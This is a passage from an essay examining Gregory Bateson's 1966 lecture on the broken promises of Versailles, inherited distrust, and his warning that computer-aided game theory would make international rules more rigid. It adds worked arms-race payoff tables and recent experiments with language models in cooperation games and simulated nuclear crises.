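The broken promise of 1918 also falls outside the legal ban on perfidy. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, abusing a merely moral protection does not count as perfidy. The 1977 protocol prohibits perfidy only when someone uses it to kill, injure or capture an enemy, and the victors' failure to carry out a political programme is a different kind of wrong. Watts thinks the law has become too narrow to protect good faith between enemies. He writes that a single act of perfidy "can permanently compromise" humanitarian dealings between them.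 His evidence is the severity of past responses, such as summary execution and the endless blood feuds that medieval honour allowed after a knight was killed by treachery. These responses show how seriously people took betrayal, but not how long distrust lasted or how often it faded.

### Sincere offers that serve as propaganda

The Fourteen Points are hard to fit into Bateson's scheme because they were both a proposal to end the war and a means of winning it. Sisson, for one, wanted a text to spread through Germany. If a peace offer is by definition not a move in the war, the speech seems to have been two incompatible things.

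Wilson's Fourteen Points speech served both as a peace offer and as a way to weaken the enemy's will to fight. Nearly every peace offer serves the side that makes it, and its author may still mean to keep it. A sensible test is whether the author would honour the terms if the enemy accepted them the next day. Wilson could have passed that test in January 1918, but he couldn't promise that the Allies would honour the terms, because they hadn't agreed to them.

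Propaganda still makes an offer harder to believe. If a government benefits from publishing generous terms even when the enemy refuses them, it has a reason to publish them whether or not it intends to keep them, so the enemy can infer little about its intentions from the offer. Propaganda also favors short, stirring paragraphs, which attract more readers than careful ones but leave out the conditions. Readers may then expect more than the author meant to give, and could feel betrayed even though nobody lied. This possibility fits the history better than Bateson's account, in which Creel used an honest man to deceive the Germans.

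### From a broken promise to inherited distrust

Bateson compared the damage to Germany to the harm a father does by breaking a promise he made to his son in highly moral terms. The boy will be angry, and his moral attitudes will get worse for as long as he feels the "unfair whiplash" of his treatment. Bateson believed that German politics had suffered this kind of "demoralization" and that it had then spread from Germany to the victors.

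The deutero-learning that Bateson had described in 1942 plausibly explains why the harm lasts. The boy learns that he won't get this present, and he also learns what to expect of promises. Because his father spoke of right and wrong, he may conclude that moral talk is just a way of getting what one wants. Such lessons tend to last. Bateson argued elsewhere that habits save effort because people don't re-examine the assumptions behind them each time. Distrust also persists because someone who refuses every offer never finds out which ones were honest.

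Bateson's best evidence for the pain involved came from a porpoise. Her trainer rewarded a behaviour with fish in one session, then withheld fish in the next until she did something different. For fourteen sessions she mostly repeated whatever had worked the time before. Being in the wrong upset her so much that the trainer often gave her fish she hadn't earned, to preserve their relationship. In the fifteenth session she performed eight conspicuous actions, four of them never before seen in her species. Bateson concluded that breaking an animal's rules for understanding an important relationship can cause severe pain, but also that an animal that withstands it may become more creative. The unearned fish also suggest that generosity can keep a damaged relationship going, though the lecture mentions only the harm.

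A nation has no single memory, as a boy or a porpoise does. The Germans who felt cheated in 1919 had to pass the feeling on through families, schools and political speeches, so what their children learned depended on what adults chose to tell them. This process differs from one person's loss of trust, and people can interrupt or exploit it.

Bateson's next comparison was with the house of Atreus in Greek myth. Thyestes commits adultery with the wife of his brother Atreus. Atreus then kills Thyestes's children and serves them to him at a peacemaking feast. Thyestes's surviving son, Aegisthus, murders Atreus's son Agamemnon, and Agamemnon's son Orestes kills Aegisthus and his own mother, Clytemnestra. The feast is a good image of a false peace and its consequences. But Bateson wanted the story to show how later generations go mad because they don't know how the trouble began, whereas these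 characters do know. Aegisthus gives the feast as his reason for the murder in Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, so the myth shows that hatred can last because people remember its cause.

Bateson used an analogy with LSD to explain the effect of ignorance. Someone who knowingly takes the drug can make sense of feeling crazy, while someone who takes it by accident is terrified. He thought his student audience was like the person who takes it by accident, because they lived with the "hate, distrust, and hypocrisy" that followed Versailles but hardly any of them knew what had happened there. The analogy is a persuasive description of confusion, but it doesn't show that Versailles was the cause, and a false explanation might comfort a frightened person as well as a true one.

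He also thought this inheritance explained the students' moral outlook. Before 1914, he said, people accepted that a little hypocrisy and compromise made life comfortable. His example was Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon Revisited*, in which Mrs Ydgrun rearranges the facts so that nobody is disgraced or executed. After the great deception, the young became puritanical about hypocrisy. They distrusted large schemes and talk of the "general good", and preferred to do right in small, particular things. Bateson sympathized and told them they were "perfectly correct that something is wrong".

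If Bateson was right, the consequences for peace were serious, because people who despise compromise find it hard to settle a war. But his examples are weak evidence for a change in 1919. Butler's novel is a satire, which suggests that some people already objected to the hypocrisy. The line Bateson quoted against the "General Good" is by William Blake, who wrote it about a century before Versailles. And students in 1966 had the Vietnam War to be angry about, regardless of what they knew about Woodrow Wilson.

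Better evidence would have to separate the effects of a broken promise from those of an ordinary loss. In an experiment, two groups could lose the same amount of money, but only one would lose it after a partner had promised to share it. If Bateson was right, that group should afterwards trust both the partner and strangers less, especially if the partner had made the promise in moral language. Historians could similarly compare how readily later enemies accepted offers from states that had kept their armistice terms and from states that had broken them. To test the claim about inheritance, researchers would also need to find out whether children who know about the original betrayal are less distrustful than those who don't.

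West Germany does not fit easily with Bateson's prediction that the effects would last "another couple of generations". By 1966 it had been a NATO ally of Britain, France and the United States for eleven years. Bateson could have replied that the alliance came about only after another war, a total defeat and the creation of a new state. But if such deep distrust could fade within one lifetime, later events can alter the setting more easily than his account of Versailles allows.

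## The warning about computers, game theory and fixed rules

Bateson believed people could still change the expectations Versailles had left behind, but he feared governments were making this harder. He told the students that the state departments of several nations were using game theory, "backed up by computers", to decide international policy.

In Bateson's account, officials first work out what seem to be the rules by which nations deal with one another. They feed these into a computer, along with the distribution of weapons, strategic points and grievances, and ask which move will minimize their country's chances of losing. They feel some temptation to obey the answer, because someone who follows a computer is "a little less responsible" than someone who makes up their own mind. But anyone who takes the advice also affirms the rules behind it. Rivals no doubt have computers too and affirm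 the rules they have fed into theirs, so the rules that Bateson thought needed changing become "more and more rigid".

The doubtful step in Bateson's argument is the claim that following the advice affirms the rules. A government can build missiles because its rival is building them and still wish that both would stop. But the rival's officials can't see that wish. They have to infer the rules from what other countries do, so each new missile gives them another reason to tell their own computer that countries build missiles. Bateson didn't spell this out, but it turns his point into an ordinary feedback loop, in which the rules can become more fixed even if nobody approves of them.

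His remark about responsibility is harder to assess, since he gave no evidence for it. An official who can point to a printout may well feel less exposed to blame. The more serious danger may be that a computer makes it easier to overlook the choices people still make about the data and the question.

Bateson said much less about manipulation. He remarked that people now understood organized systems far better than Creel could have as a premature "applied scientist", and warned that "any understanding can be used in destructive ways". This implies that a later Creel could deceive people more effectively, but Bateson didn't describe how. He also wondered what "the computerization of all government dossiers" might lead to, but didn't answer. Based on his idea of a setting, one possible answer is that a file following someone from office to office could determine what every official expects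 of them, long after the episode that led to it.

### The letter to Norbert Wiener and the essay on Bali

Bateson had held this view for more than thirteen years. *Schizophrenic Techniques*, an essay in the journal *The Scholar & Feminist Online*, quotes a letter he wrote to Wiener on 22 September 1952. He told Wiener that applying game theory would "reinforce the players' acceptance of the rules and competitive premises" and make it harder for them to imagine other ways of dealing with each other. He conceded that the analysts at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, probably gave useful short-term advice on matters such as intercepting aircraft or "bamboozling hostile diplomats". But he thought that in the long run, using game theory would make the diplomats more hostile and force people to see themselves and others as "Von Neumannian robots".

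Bateson accepted that von Neumann had to produce a static theory, with fixed rules and aims, before anyone could attempt a theory of change. He objected to acting on the static theory because using it changes people, and he suspected it changed them in a "paranoidal direction".

Bateson had already compared game theory with real life in a 1949 essay on Bali. *Schizophrenic Techniques* overstates when it describes the essay as an assault on game theories. Bateson began with a von Neumann game and asked what he would have to change to make it resemble Balinese society. Von Neumann's players understand the whole game from the start, want more of one thing, such as money, and can go on losing forever without dying or getting bored. People have to learn, and the rules of their games gradually become part of their character. They also need many things in tolerable amounts, as a body needs both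 calcium and vitamins. But in a contest they tend to reduce all these values to a single score.

Bateson thought the Balinese had largely avoided this. They learned as children to avoid escalating contests, and they tried to keep the community steady in everyday dealings and on the village council. Two men who quarrelled could register the quarrel with a local official and agree that whoever spoke to the other would pay a fine. *Schizophrenic Techniques* faults him for thinking the Balinese nonviolent and missing the bloodshed about to break out in Indonesia. Bali is therefore poor evidence that such arrangements keep the peace, but the registered quarrel illustrates how opponents can agree on rules that limit their conflict.

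### An arms race in numbers

An example, which is not Bateson's, makes the argument easier to test. Two states each decide whether to arm or disarm. The first number in each cell is State A's result, and higher numbers are better.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by arming whatever B does: A gets 4 instead of 3 if B disarms, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms. The same is true for B, so a computer working from this table will advise both to arm. They then get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by disarming. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

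In a small example of Bateson's point, the computer can only output "arm" or "disarm". It can't output a proposal to change the table, because that would be a message about the game, like the invitation to play chess.

Now suppose both states accept an inspectorate that can impose a penalty of 2 on any state that arms.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

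If B disarms, A gets 3 by disarming and 2 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by disarming and 0 by arming. The same computer now advises both to disarm. Before the penalty, arming was worth 1 more in each case, so any penalty above 1 would have been enough.

The main reply to Bateson is that game theory can compare rules as well as moves. In one branch of it, mechanism design, researchers start from a desired result and look for rules under which self-interested players will reach it.

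Repetition can also help, even without a penalty. Suppose that after each round of the first game there is an 80 per cent chance of another, and that each state disarms until the other arms, then arms forever. A state that keeps disarming can expect five rounds at 3 each, or 15 in total. A state that arms at once can expect 4, then four more rounds at 2 each, or 12 in total. Disarming gives the higher expected total whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

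The threat of endless distrust keeps both sides honest, but a single betrayal, or a mistake that looks like one, leaves them arming against each other permanently. Bateson would have recognized this drawback, because he thought roughly the same thing had happened after Versailles.

Recent experiments with language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, support the case for changing the rules. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four games, including the game in the first table above with every score reduced by one point. Under the original rules, the models achieved on average 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. This rose to 59 per cent when the same players met repeatedly, 70 per cent when they could hand their decisions to a mediator, and 80 per cent when they could agree contracts with payments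 attached. The models proposed the contracts themselves and voted on them. But every contract they accepted was certain to be kept, which nobody can guarantee between sovereign states. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that universal defection remains a possible equilibrium under the new rules, so better rules don't make cooperation certain.

Bateson's deeper objection was that the payoffs, which the tables treat as fixed, can change. If years of treating each other as opponents add 2 to what each state gets from arming, the penalty of 2 no longer works. A designer can allow for this only by knowing how using the theory will change the players. In his letter to Wiener, Bateson offered a suspicion about that but no measurements.

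Bateson had once come close to mechanism design himself. In a wartime essay on morale, he called for a peace treaty that would bring out the best in the enemy, and suggested that Germany and the Allies might both submit to "some abstract principle" instead of to each other. He thought a scientific approach could solve the problem. In the lecture, he says the rules need changing but makes no comparable proposal.

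### Game theorists and governments in the 1960s

Game theorists varied more in their views than the lecture suggests. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, distinguished fights, in which people try to harm an opponent, from games, in which they try to outwit one, and debates, in which they try to convince one. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he attacked strategists who treated nuclear war as a problem in calculation. He came close to Bateson's view in valuing the prisoner's dilemma as a case where two people can each reason correctly and both end up worse off.

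Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most conflicts mix opposed interests with shared ones. He studied how threats and promises alter what the other side expects, and he treated changing the game as part of playing it. He later said he had learned more about strategic behaviour "from reading ancient Greek history and by looking at salesmanship" than from studying game theory. Even *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, a critical article in the magazine *Dissent*, granted that he recognized the theory's limitations. One of his most influential ideas was that the superpowers would be less likely to fight if each protected the weapons it kept for retaliation. The historian of science Benjamin Wilson traces Schelling's version of this idea to his training in Keynesian economic modelling.

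Computers were certainly part of strategic studies by 1966, though hardly in the way Bateson described. That January the U.S. Naval Institute (1966) reported that federal agencies were using games to study political, economic and strategic policy, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff operated a Joint War Games Agency. The nearest thing to Bateson's machine was TEMPER, a computer model of the Cold War. The agency received Raytheon's account of its theory, *TEMPER, Volume II, The Theory of the Model* (1965), eight months before Bateson's lecture. The program could represent up to 39 groups of nations, using data on 117 countries. It simulated how conflicts might develop rather than calculating the best next move.

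The agency also had outsiders examine the model's rules, so its officials were not simply following the computer's output. In *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations*, Pool, White and colleagues (1966) assessed how well science supported the model's main assumptions and whether those assumptions were relevant to managing a crisis.

Later history makes Bateson look more perceptive. Rohde's *People of the Machine* describes experts who, from the 1950s, wanted computers to help foreign-policy analysts make better decisions, not to replace them. After the Vietnam War, as the Defense Department became more involved, their work gave way to systems in which prediction replaced understanding. Rohde has also studied the Crisis Early Warning and Monitoring System, which an American team began designing in the late 1960s to forecast conflicts earlier and more accurately than people could. According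 to the Ford School's *Joy Rohde publishes article in Isis* (2018), the designers' enthusiasm for computing overshadowed their commitment to human agency. Bateson saw the temptation early, but this history doesn't support his statement that several governments were already deciding policy this way.

His 1952 version fits the evidence better, because an intellectual framework can harden assumptions without any computer. *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a chapter on Cold War strategy, finds that social scientists influenced it mostly indirectly, through the "intellectual frameworks and mental road maps" that shaped how presidents thought about nuclear weapons.

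But the rules proved less rigid than Bateson predicted. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against missiles. The two governments had discussed the game they were in and agreed to change it, though a supporter of Bateson could say that the treaty only made the mutual threat official.

Researchers have now put language models in something like the situation Bateson described. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. But Payne made one side's gain the other's loss and awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so the models may just have been following harsh rules. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds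 and colleagues (2026) put versions of 151 multiple-choice scenarios to eight models, five times each. Nuclear use made up under 2 per cent of the answers about escalation, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of those prompts. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The most relevant result for Bateson comes from a small extra check, in which Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to arms-control questions that had allowed only cooperation or refusal. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. This supports Bateson's point that the rules people feed in shape the advice, though it also suggests that a machine can propose different rules if someone lets it. No government acted on any of this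 advice, so the experiments can't show whether following it would make international rules more rigid.

### A different philosophy of control

Bateson called cybernetics the biggest bite mankind had taken from the Tree of Knowledge in two thousand years, and said most such bites had proved indigestible. He warned that "we cannot trust it to keep us from sin", but he ended by hoping it might lead to "a new and perhaps more human outlook" and change "our philosophy of control".

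He didn't explain that phrase to the students, but his essay on Bali suggests a meaning. Following the British cybernetician Ross Ashby, Bateson thought that a complex system lasts only if nothing in it grows without limit and some of its parts remain free to vary. A tightrope walker stays up by constantly varying the force on the balancing pole, and an engineer who clamped the moving balls of an engine's governor would probably lose control of the engine's speed. A government that thinks only of minimizing its chance of losing pushes a single quantity as far as it will go, and its neighbours respond. The caution is sensible, but a minister in a crisis couldn't use it to decide which quantities to limit, or how far.

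The lecture comes first on a reading list from the ANU School of Cybernetics in Australia because the list is in order of date. The list also includes work on "the new cybernetics" by the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, the school's founding director.

Bateson's daughter, the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson, made fuller use of the lecture when the American Society for Cybernetics gave her its Norbert Wiener medal. In *Mary Catherine Bateson’s note of thanks (and warning) to the ASC*, she quoted the lecture's closing hope, which she thought depended on thinking about whole systems instead of separate, competing interests. She applied it to climate change, which she thought required "a whole new order of cooperation". She also blamed an ideology that "accepts deception as a means to winning", connecting the lecture's two subjects more directly than her father had.

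She feared that modern weapons could turn zero-sum thinking, the belief that one side can gain only what another loses, into "a lose-lose outcome for the entire planet". "Zero-sum" and "lose-lose" are game theorists' terms. Climate change can present governments with the same difficulty as the arms race above. A country may gain most by not cutting its emissions while the others cut theirs, even when its leaders understand the whole system perfectly. Governments that understand the system may look for new rules, but they will still need an agreement that each can trust the others to keep.
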